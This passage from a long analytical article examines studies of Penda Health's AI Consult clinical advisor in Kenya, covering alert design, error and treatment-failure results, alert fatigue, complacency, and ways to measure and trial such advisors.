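The new trigger also caused a loop. If a red alert about an earlier stage appeared while an officer was typing, the software treated acknowledging the alert as a sign that the officer had finished the current section. It then checked the half-written text, which could produce another red alert. The engineers fixed this by stopping acknowledgements from triggering a check.

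Red alerts were also too sensitive at first. The model often flagged details missing from the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required officers to drastically change how they wrote notes. Penda relaxed the threshold for history and kept red alerts for missing vital signs, which officers need to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Some false triggers appeared only after launch. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

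Penda set these thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of red, yellow and green cases. This is easier than training a new model, but it gives less control than a numerical cut-off. A designer can't, for example, limit alerts to cases with more than a 20% chance of error, and has to test each new wording to find out how many alerts it produces.

The first design of the background version had only red pop-ups. Penda added yellow responses for moderate problems that didn't justify an interruption. It added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case an alert appeared.

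The tick shows officers that the check has run, which an empty screen can't do. But it also looks like approval, and the approval is often wrong. Physicians who reviewed the notes for Korom and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the last response on the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the last response on the treatment was green. After a final red response, the rates were higher, at 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours are informative. Njeri compares the feedback to a superior who might say "you're doing okay", but the error rates after a green response don't justify that much reassurance.

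Responses became too slow when many officers began using the tool at once, which Penda's staff noticed only when they watched officers at work in every clinic. A slow response, like a check at the pharmacy, may come after the officer has already acted. Penda rewrote the software so that responses took less than three seconds on average. It also chose the model GPT-4o partly for its speed, having found that quick feedback mattered more than the extra ability of models that reason longer before answering.

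### The quality-improvement study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. AI Consult ran in shadow mode for the other half. The first month was an induction period, and the main results come from the seven weeks after it. Physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

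Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives the size of the first group as 20,859, which would make the total correct, so 20,589 is probably a typo with two digits swapped. The error is too small to affect the conclusions.

Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. AI Consult prevented roughly one treatment error in every 14 visits, but about half of all visits still had one. Many of these errors were probably minor, since the physicians also judged things like patient education and follow-up instructions.

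The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error. When two of them reviewed the same visit, their agreement scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide a real improvement than to create a false one. A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in what officers recorded rather than in what they did.

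The tool also made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it. If that difference is typical, officers spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error prevented, though the tool also prevented other kinds of errors in that time.

In follow-up calls about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

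### Getting officers to act on red alerts

Penda's main measure of whether officers used the advice was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one stage ended with a red response. If an officer fixes the problem, the software checks again and usually returns yellow or green.

At the start, this rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing few decisions. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. According to OpenAI, officers often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were. The alerts also didn't appear reliably in the early weeks.

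In March, Penda began a campaign to get officers to act on the alerts. Managers and respected colleagues explained the tool and coached officers individually. Training sessions used real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert. Penda also showed each officer their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

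The tool's effect on errors also seemed to grow. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool during the induction period and 13% lower afterwards, though the margins of error overlap. Korom and colleagues credit the campaign, but Penda also made the alerts faster, more relevant and more reliable during the induction period, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Ranking officers by this rate puts pressure on them to obey. The rate counts a justified refusal as a failure, and officers can lower it by rewording the notes until the response changes. One officer complained that the model kept flagging injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. By the end of the study, the officers with the lowest rates left nothing in red, which could reflect excellent care or automatic compliance. The officers with the highest rates got worse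 again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged from the tool.

Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first response at any stage was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. Changes to the model's instructions can't easily explain this, because the same software checked both groups. This is some of the best evidence that an advisor can improve the work people do before they see an alert. However, nobody removed the tool afterwards to test whether the improvement would last without it.

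Even 35% is a high rate for alerts about safety-critical problems. Njeri says that her team may see five or six patients an hour, so about two visits an hour would have a red alert. The physicians did find errors in a large share of visits, so many of these alerts were probably warranted. But few of the errors can have been emergencies, and the same pop-up appears for an incomplete plan and for a child who needs oxygen, so officers have to work out for themselves which alerts are urgent. Moving the less urgent ones to yellow would make that easier.

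### The two deaths

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI Consult group and five about the comparison group. Each group had one death. Korom and colleagues state that both were potentially preventable "with correct AI Consult use", but the details show that this conclusion is too simple.

The patient who died in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. AI Consult generated several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running in shadow mode, so the officer could not see them. The tool might have prevented this death, but the case provides no evidence of how officers respond to alerts.

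The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level. The infant's officer did have the tool, which generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. This happened early in the induction period, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether officers acknowledged them. The officer may have ignored the alerts or never seen them. The paper's discussion says that officers with the tool sometimes ignored critical alerts, but this death can't be counted as an example.

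The paper also reports that AI Consult never actively caused harm. In three cases, though, it failed to suggest a safer alternative, and one of these involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Korom and colleagues treat such cases as limitations because the tool didn't change what the officer did. This reasoning assumes that the officer didn't take the lack of a warning as a sign that the treatment was safe.

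### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

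The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

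The raw figures can show more failures with the tool while the adjusted figures show fewer, if the patients in the tool group came more often from clinics where failures were common. Here is an invented example.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 200 (4%) | 18 of 600 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 800 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

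Within each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool. But the overall rate is higher with the tool, because most patients treated with it went to clinic A, where failures are more common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The real trial had large imbalances of this kind. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. Uneven numbers of patients per officer could have had a similar effect. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is very uncertain because there were only 196 failures in total. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems.

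Michigan Public reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is a reduction in adjusted odds. Slightly more patients in the tool's group had treatment failures, but readers could easily take the report to mean that fewer did. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the reporter that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

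The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. The share of patients who benefit would rise by less than the odds. If 60% of diagnoses would have been appropriate without the tool, a 74% rise in the odds would bring that to about 72%.

Part of this gain may again have been in the written notes, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into them. When the researchers looked at specific decisions, they found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for patients with fever, in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in care for malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

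Better care may also not reduce treatment failures as the trial defined them. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does. Others may be dissatisfied when an officer correctly refuses them a drug. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. If patients given only appropriate medicines also return to Penda more often, good prescribing could increase the count of failures.

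### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated about 92% of the advice as definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%) safe and appropriate, 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral.

The panel judged whether the advice was good, not whether the officer's decision was wrong, so the 92% is not a positive predictive value. Advice to record a missing detail, for example, can be safe and appropriate without being worth an interruption.

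Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues chart the distribution of these judgments.

| What the officer did | Alerts | Panel judged it justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

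In most of the unjustified decisions, therefore, the officer had followed some of the advice. The panel seems to have expected officers to do nearly everything the model recommended. This is a strict standard, since an officer who corrects a dangerous dose but doesn't book the suggested follow-up visit has dealt with the most important problem. The panel also judged refusals much more harshly than Slight and colleagues, who found most overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate.

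Alert fatigue could explain some of the unjustified decisions. Red alerts were frequent in the earlier study, and a busy officer may close one after a glance. But officers at least partly followed 77% of the advice, which suggests they read most of the alerts, unless they would have made many of the suggested changes anyway.

Officers may also have disagreed with the advice for good reasons. In the 2025 study, one officer said that the model gave a red response to single immediate doses because it classified them as incomplete treatment. Others wanted the advice to match Kenyan guidelines more closely.

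Or the officers may have agreed with the advice but been unable to follow it. They told Obong'o and colleagues that the first version sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests their clinics didn't usually perform. Penda later gave the model more information about local conditions, but a clinic can still run out of a drug, and a patient may be unable to pay for a test.

The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the review only compared the alerts with what officers then wrote. An officer who closes the pop-up unread, one who reads it and disagrees, and one who can't get the drug may all leave the same notes. If they give no reason, a reviewer is likely to judge all three decisions unjustified. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to record how long each alert stayed open, ask officers about a sample of alerts soon after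 the visit, and check which drugs and tests were available that day.

The remedy depends on the explanation. Fewer alerts would help with fatigue, and better information about patients and guidelines would help with disagreement. If the drug is out of stock, the pharmacy needs to restock it, and changing the advisor will do little beyond letting it suggest a substitute.

### Comparing the two studies

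| | Quality-improvement study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January 30 to April 18 | April 22 to July 16 |
| Clinical officers | 106 | 103 |
| Effort to increase use | Coaching and peer comparison from March | None added |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
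| Median visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The two results are compatible. Both studies found that physicians rated the notes more highly when officers had the tool, and neither found a clear benefit to patients. Both assigned officers at random, so the trial is stronger mainly because it had more complete follow-up and was independent.

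The lack of added coaching in the trial may have weakened the tool's effect. In the first study, officers changed few decisions until the campaign began. Visit times fit this explanation, since officers in the trial spent hardly any longer with patients when they had the tool. But the trial began in the same network only four days after the first study ended, so some officers with the tool had probably already received coaching. Some in the comparison group had probably learned from months of using the tool, which would make it look less useful than it is.

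OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the first study, chose the physicians who reviewed the notes and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. The physicians didn't know which visits involved the tool, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their ratings, but the company still had an interest in how the results were analysed and presented. OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting, though it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda.

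Both studies used GPT-4o, which later models have far surpassed. By July 2025, OpenAI had reported that its o3 model scored twice as high as GPT-4o on the company's test of health-related answers. A current model would probably catch more errors and give fewer green ticks to wrong treatments. It might also be better at reserving red alerts for real dangers, if it could still answer within a few seconds. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a modern advisor could find. It may be more useful for predicting whether officers would follow the advice, because the panel approved of about 92% of GPT-4o's advice and officers still followed less than a fifth of it in full.

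## Choosing what to measure

The panel in the Kenyan trial judged both the quality of each red alert and the officer's response to it. Most evaluations of alerts record only the response, usually as an override rate, because software can easily count clicks, while judging an alert's quality takes experts' time.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose two groups of doctors each receive 100 challenges, of which 40 are warranted, and each group overrides 60.

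| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted challenges accepted | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Unwarranted challenges accepted | 0 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Override rate | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 0 | 60 |

To count wrong decisions, we assume that a doctor who gives up a right decision replaces it with a wrong one. Without an advisor, 40 of these decisions would have been wrong. Group A therefore gains as much as it could from the advisor, while Group B would be better off without it.

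Software logs can also miscount overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The log recorded 200 overrides, but a review of the patients' records found 355, because many doctors had dropped an order and then entered it again. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides.

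### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers who write about alert fatigue seldom measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors. Only one review gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts appeared and ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

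Ray and colleagues cite a study that illustrates why this matters. Clinicians were most often wrong to override drug-interaction alerts, but they overrode some other types more often. General fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert. This pattern suggests that clinicians underestimated drug interactions in particular, perhaps because those alerts were badly designed. If so, emphasizing the severity of an interaction might work better than showing fewer alerts, which could leave some dangerous combinations unflagged.

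They propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences. This requires four kinds of data:

- a baseline from before fatigue could develop
- expert judgments of whether responses were appropriate, both at the baseline and later
- records of other things that affect responses, such as workload, the season and changes to the advisor
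- enough follow-up to distinguish a lasting fall from a bad month

The baseline may be the hardest to get. The first weeks with a new advisor are unusual, because people are still learning to use it and engineers are still fixing it. Clinicians may also already be tired of alerts when it arrives, as those in Ancker's study may have been. Ray and colleagues describe their measure as hypothetical and say it needs testing.

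It can also hide alert fatigue when few alerts are warranted. In the Seoul study, 92.4% of doctors' responses were appropriate, but only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, and doctors acted on just 13 of those. If they had dismissed every alert unread, they would have responded appropriately to the other 354 and scored slightly higher, at 92.7%.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well people work with AI. Before using a question, they find out how often someone would pass it by just sending back the AI's answer. The designer of an advisor can likewise calculate how a doctor would score by accepting every challenge or by dismissing every one. If either approach would score well, the measure needs to change, in this case by scoring responses to warranted and unwarranted challenges separately.

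### Six measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correction rate | Warranted challenges that lead to a right decision ÷ all warranted challenges |
| Abandonment rate | Unwarranted challenges that lead the person to give up a right decision ÷ all unwarranted challenges |
| First-draft error rate | Decisions that are wrong before any challenge ÷ all decisions |
| Silent error rate | Wrong decisions among those the advisor doesn't challenge ÷ all decisions it doesn't challenge |
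| Time cost | Average time per case with the advisor − average time without it |
| Final outcome | Cases that end badly ÷ all cases |

Group A has a correction rate of 100% (40/40) and an abandonment rate of 0% (0/60). Group B has a correction rate of 25% (10/40) and an abandonment rate of 50% (30/60).

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures closely related to these rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who was wrong at first switched to the right answer when the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who was right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. The correction rate corresponds to relative AI reliance, and the abandonment rate is one minus relative self-reliance.

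Both pairs require a record of the person's first decision. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether the AI changed the person's mind or the person agreed with it all along. If the advisor waits for a decision, this record is already available, as long as the software saves the original order before the doctor edits it. When there are more than two options, the evaluator should also check what the person switched to, since replacing one wrong drug with another shouldn't count as a correction.

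Combining the two rates into one score loses information. If an AI is usually right, people can improve the combined score just by agreeing with it more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

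The correction and abandonment rates cover only the cases where the advisor challenges a decision, so they can miss complacency entirely. In the earlier example, an advisor checks 1,000 prescriptions, catches 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly challenges 10% of the right ones. If doctors become complacent and write 80 wrong prescriptions instead of 50, the first-draft error rate rises from 5% to 8% and the silent error rate from 1.2% to 1.9%, although the advisor is as accurate as before.

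The first-draft error rate is the better early warning, because the silent error rate also changes when the advisor gets better or worse. The first-draft rate also takes fewer checks to track. For an 80% chance of detecting these changes, reviewers would need to check roughly 1,000 prescriptions in each period, compared with more than 4,000 unchallenged ones for the silent rate. The silent rate is still worth estimating, because it covers the errors that nobody has flagged.

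Evaluations should count the time an advisor adds to the whole case, including any extra tests and notes, not just the seconds an alert is on the screen. They should also report that time beside the benefit. In Kenya, Korom and colleagues observed that officers whose work triggered many AI Consult alerts had longer visits but also a greater reduction in treatment errors. An evaluation that measured only time would have rated the tool worst for these officers, even though it seemed to help them most.

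All of these measures except the final outcome give a missing form and a fatal dose the same weight. An evaluator can weight errors by harm, but many small successes could still outweigh a disaster. Peh and colleagues cap the score a person can get after a serious failure, instead of subtracting a few points. An evaluator could similarly set a minimum correction rate for the most dangerous errors and reject any advisor that falls below it, however good its average.

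### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

Doctors might correct fewer errors because they can no longer tell good challenges from bad ones, or because they have become reluctant to accept any challenge. Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice. In the terms used here, their formulas are

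*d′* = *z*(correction rate) − *z*(abandonment rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(correction rate) + *z*(abandonment rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The first quantity, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discernment and is zero for someone who accepts warranted and unwarranted challenges equally often. The second, *c*, measures reluctance and is positive for someone who tends to reject challenges and negative for someone who tends to accept them.

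When people disagreed with the AI in the ten datasets, their correction rate was 34% and their abandonment rate was 20%. Since *z*(34%) is −0.41 and *z*(20%) is −0.84, *d′* is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63. These people could barely tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to accept either.

The AI was right in about 62% of those disagreements. People ended up with the right answer in about 51% of them, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. With the same discernment and no reluctance (*c* = 0), they would have been right about 58% of the time. The best possible level of reluctance would have raised this to 63%, hardly better than always accepting the AI's answer. When discernment is this low, letting people override a fairly accurate advisor adds almost nothing to accuracy.

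The same analysis leads to a different interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, participants accepted wrong advice 28% of the time and right advice only 30% of the time, so *d′* was just 0.04. They mostly kept their own answers whether or not the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues had focused on the 72% of right answers that participants kept when the AI wrongly disagreed, and took this as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. When the words behind the AI's prediction were highlighted, acceptance of right advice rose to 39%, while acceptance of wrong advice was about 31%. This raised *d′* to 0.23, which is still low.

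The formulas don't work for Group A, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common solution is to add 0.5 to each number of acceptances and 1 to each number of challenges. Group A's *d′* is then about 4.7 and Group B's is −0.7. The negative value means Group B accepts unwarranted challenges more readily than warranted ones.

Fatigue and complacency should affect these quantities differently. The next table shows a hypothetical example in which doctors receive 40 warranted and 60 unwarranted challenges when the advisor is new, and the same number of each a year later.

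| | Warranted challenges accepted | Unwarranted challenges accepted | Override rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New advisor | 32 | 12 | 56% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| A year later: harder to persuade | 20 | 3 | 77% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| A year later: no longer reading closely | 11 | 12 | 77% | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| A year later: accepting without checking | 38 | 51 | 11% | 0.61 | −1.34 |

Alert fatigue should first make doctors more reluctant to accept challenges. They still read the challenges, so *c* rises and *d′* stays about the same. If fatigue gets so bad that they stop reading, *d′* should fall too. The override rate is 77% in both situations, but each calls for a different response. Doctors who still read the challenges may respond to evidence that the advisor is usually right. Doctors who have stopped reading won't notice that evidence, so the designer has to reduce the number of challenges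 first.

Doctors who trust the advisor too much should shift the other way on *c*, accepting more challenges of both kinds. Their *d′* should also fall, because they no longer examine the evidence. An evaluator who looked only at the 11% override rate might wrongly conclude that the advisor was working very well.

The same theory applies to how people check their own drafts, where complacency does most of its harm. Some reliance on the advisor's silence is reasonable, as with the factory inspector's green light, and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) treats it as a change of threshold. Complacency should also reduce *d′* for unchallenged drafts, because people who look less closely are worse at telling a sound draft from a faulty one. Evaluators can measure this by planting errors, since they then know which drafts are faulty. An evaluation would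 have to test these predictions from the theory.

### Establishing who was right

Every measure here except added time depends on someone judging which decisions were wrong or which cases ended badly. For most decisions, that means asking experts to review the records.

The reviewers need to judge separately whether the advisor followed its rule and whether the decision was right for the patient. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, used separate criteria for whether an alert was appropriate and whether the override was. In the measures above, a challenge counts as unwarranted if the decision was right, even if the advisor followed its rule, as with the patient who had fallen ill on metformin.

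Reviewers should not know what the advisor said or what the doctor did in response, because a fluent objection can persuade a reviewer as easily as it can persuade a doctor. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged 300 overrides without knowing how often each doctor overrode alerts, which prevented a doctor's reputation from affecting the verdict. But they knew every case was an override. It would be better to mix challenged and unchallenged decisions, show reviewers only the information the doctor had at the time, and reveal the challenge after their verdict. If a doctor had a reason that isn't in the record, reviewers can then consider it in a second verdict.

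At least two people should judge each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, kappa was excellent, between 0.79 and 0.97. In Seoul it was 0.47 for whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 for whether doctors' responses were appropriate. A low kappa can be misleading when nearly all cases fall into one category. If two reviewers each rate 92% of responses as appropriate, they will agree 85% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.28 means that they agree on about 89% of cases. Evaluators should report both kappa and the percentage of cases on which reviewers agree.

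High agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are right, because people who apply the same checklist can make the same mistakes. The studies in that review used their own criteria, and the share of drug-interaction overrides rated appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of that variation probably comes from differences in the criteria rather than in the doctors' decisions.

Occasional mistakes by reviewers distort the correction rate most when warranted challenges are rare. Suppose the Seoul doctors had responded perfectly, accepting all 28 relevant alerts and dismissing the other 354, but reviewers misjudged a random tenth of the alerts. The reviewers would have labelled about 61 alerts as relevant, including 35 that weren't, and the doctors' correction rate would have appeared to be only 42%, close to the 46% (13 of 28) found in the study. The study's reviewers settled disagreements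 by discussion, which probably removed many mistakes, but a rate based on a few rare cases is still weak evidence. A second review of every alert labelled as relevant would help most.

Later outcomes can settle some cases without relying on opinion. A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, and a blood test whether a dose was too high. But if a doctor accepts a challenge and changes the drug, nobody finds out what the original drug would have done. Good decisions can also end badly. Outcomes are therefore most useful for questions whose answer doesn't depend on what the doctor did, such as which disease the patient had.

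### Using a language model as the grader

Reviewing thousands of cases is expensive, so designers may want a language model to do it. The worst choice is the model that runs the advisor. In the example with 1,000 prescriptions, the advisor misses 10 of the 50 errors and objects to 95 correct prescriptions. If the same model grades the advisor and makes the same judgments, it will count the 10 missed errors as correct prescriptions and the 95 unwarranted challenges as warranted. The advisor will appear to have a silent error rate of zero and a positive predictive value of 100%, and every doctor who rightly overrode it will appear to have made a mistake.

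Using a different model reduces this problem but may not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that models used as graders favour answers from their own family of models, or from models that work similarly. It also warns that some of this apparent favouritism may reflect real differences in quality. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely language models respond on matters involving children, found no strong pattern of this bias among its graders.

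Shared errors are a bigger concern for an advisor than favouritism. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. A grader from another company may therefore miss many of the same errors as the advisor.

Korom and colleagues are more hopeful. In their study, a model agreed with physicians more than the physicians agreed with each other, so they suggest that models could grade such studies on a larger scale once physicians have checked a subset of the ratings. The subset should include many cases where the advisor was silent. A grader could agree with physicians about nearly all prescriptions and still miss the errors that got past the advisor, because those are a tiny share of the total.

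### When a measure becomes a target

When people know how they will be judged, they can improve the score without improving the work, so a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the effects they found when a language model graded officers' notes. AI Consult also uses a language model to assess those notes, so officers who learned to satisfy the tool may have earned better grades from the grading model without giving better care.

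The simplest form of gaming is to click whatever clears an alert. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* guards against this by counting a response only if the clinician took an action such as placing an order or recording a diagnosis. Acknowledging, postponing or dismissing the alert doesn't count. This is a much better measure of engagement than clicks, but it counts a carefully considered override as no response. Opening a set of suggested orders also counts as a response, even though a clinician could open it and order nothing.

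More careful measures can be gamed too. A manager who rewards a high correction rate gives doctors a reason to enter careless drafts and then accept the corrections. Setting a low target for overrides encourages them to accept bad challenges, or to accept a challenge and re-enter the order later. Officers in Kenya could lower their "left in red" rate by rewording their notes. Designers can also raise the positive predictive value by making the advisor challenge only obvious mistakes, or reduce the silent error rate by making it challenge almost everything.

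Using the measures in pairs makes them harder to game. Careless drafts raise both the correction rate and the first-draft error rate, and accepting every challenge raises the abandonment rate. An advisor that challenges only obvious mistakes will leave more errors among the decisions it doesn't challenge. A hospital should use these figures mainly to judge the advisor, not to rank doctors, because doctors have more reason to game a score that affects their careers. Independent reviewers can check a random sample of finished cases, including some the advisor never challenged, without announcing the selection in advance.

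## Designing the trial

A hospital that tracks errors before and after introducing an advisor can't tell how much of any change the advisor caused, because staff, patients and workload change too. A randomized trial solves this problem, but it takes months and needs many clinicians. Shorter, smaller tests should come first, to find the faults that would otherwise spoil the trial.

### The stages of testing

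| Stage | What it can show about alert fatigue | What it can show about complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test on old cases | How many challenges each setting would produce | Nothing, because nobody is using the advisor |
| Shadow mode | How many challenges each person would receive, and how many would be warranted | How often people make errors without the advisor |
| Simulation with planted errors | Whether people can tell good challenges from bad ones over a few hours | Whether people catch what the advisor misses when they know it is a test |
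| Randomized trial | Whether responses get worse over months, and whether frequency is the cause | Whether first drafts become worse than those of a comparison group |
| Monitoring in use | Whether responses get worse over years, but seldom why | Whether more errors get past both the person and the advisor |

The results of **offline tests** depend on who judges the answers. Korom and colleagues report that in an early audit of AI Consult, Penda's own quality team rated 99 responses and found none unsafe. In a later review of 1,469 visits, raters judged 7.8% of the tool's responses potentially harmful. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 is about 1 in 3,000. The two teams must have used different standards or seen different kinds of cases, so a designer should have outsiders do at least some of the judging.

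**Shadow mode** then tests the advisor on live cases without showing its output to the people making the decisions. Because the software stores a score for every decision, the designer can work out afterwards how many challenges each threshold would have produced. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used shadow mode this way to choose settings for an X-ray system before radiologists saw its output. If about 30% of challenges are warranted, reviewers need to judge roughly 320 of them to estimate that share to within five percentage points. An advisor that challenges 135 of every 1,000 prescriptions would produce that many challenges from about 2,400 prescriptions.

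Many shadow-mode studies measure only the software's accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures, and far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true of the patient. That check can be difficult. In *The silent trial*, researchers tested a program that looked for blocked kidneys, and they counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery. But surgeons and patients differ in when they choose surgery, so a prediction counted as wrong could reflect a difference of opinion.

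Shadow mode also can't show how people will respond. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, shadow mode can suggest that a system might save time but can't establish that it does.

**Simulation** is the first stage in which people respond to the advisor. It can include errors the advisor misses and correct decisions it challenges, without risk to patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians treated four fictional patients and received AI advice for three, chosen at random. The researchers could compare decisions made with and without advice, and examine cases with good and poor advice separately. A simulated test of an advisor could use the same structure with more cases.

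A simulation would probably make people look more careful than they are. Someone who sees a planted error in every fourth case has good reason to keep checking, while a doctor may go days without seeing a serious error. Complacency may also take weeks to develop. Good results in a simulation are therefore weak evidence that the advisor is safe, though bad results are a strong reason to delay the launch.

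A short live pilot with a few clinicians should follow, to catch engineering faults such as the loop of red alerts that Penda found in testing.

Monitoring continues after the trial for as long as people use the advisor. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI systems in routine use. Monitoring is more informative if a few randomly chosen clinicians start using the advisor later than the rest, because they serve as a comparison group until they start.

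### Cases, people or sites

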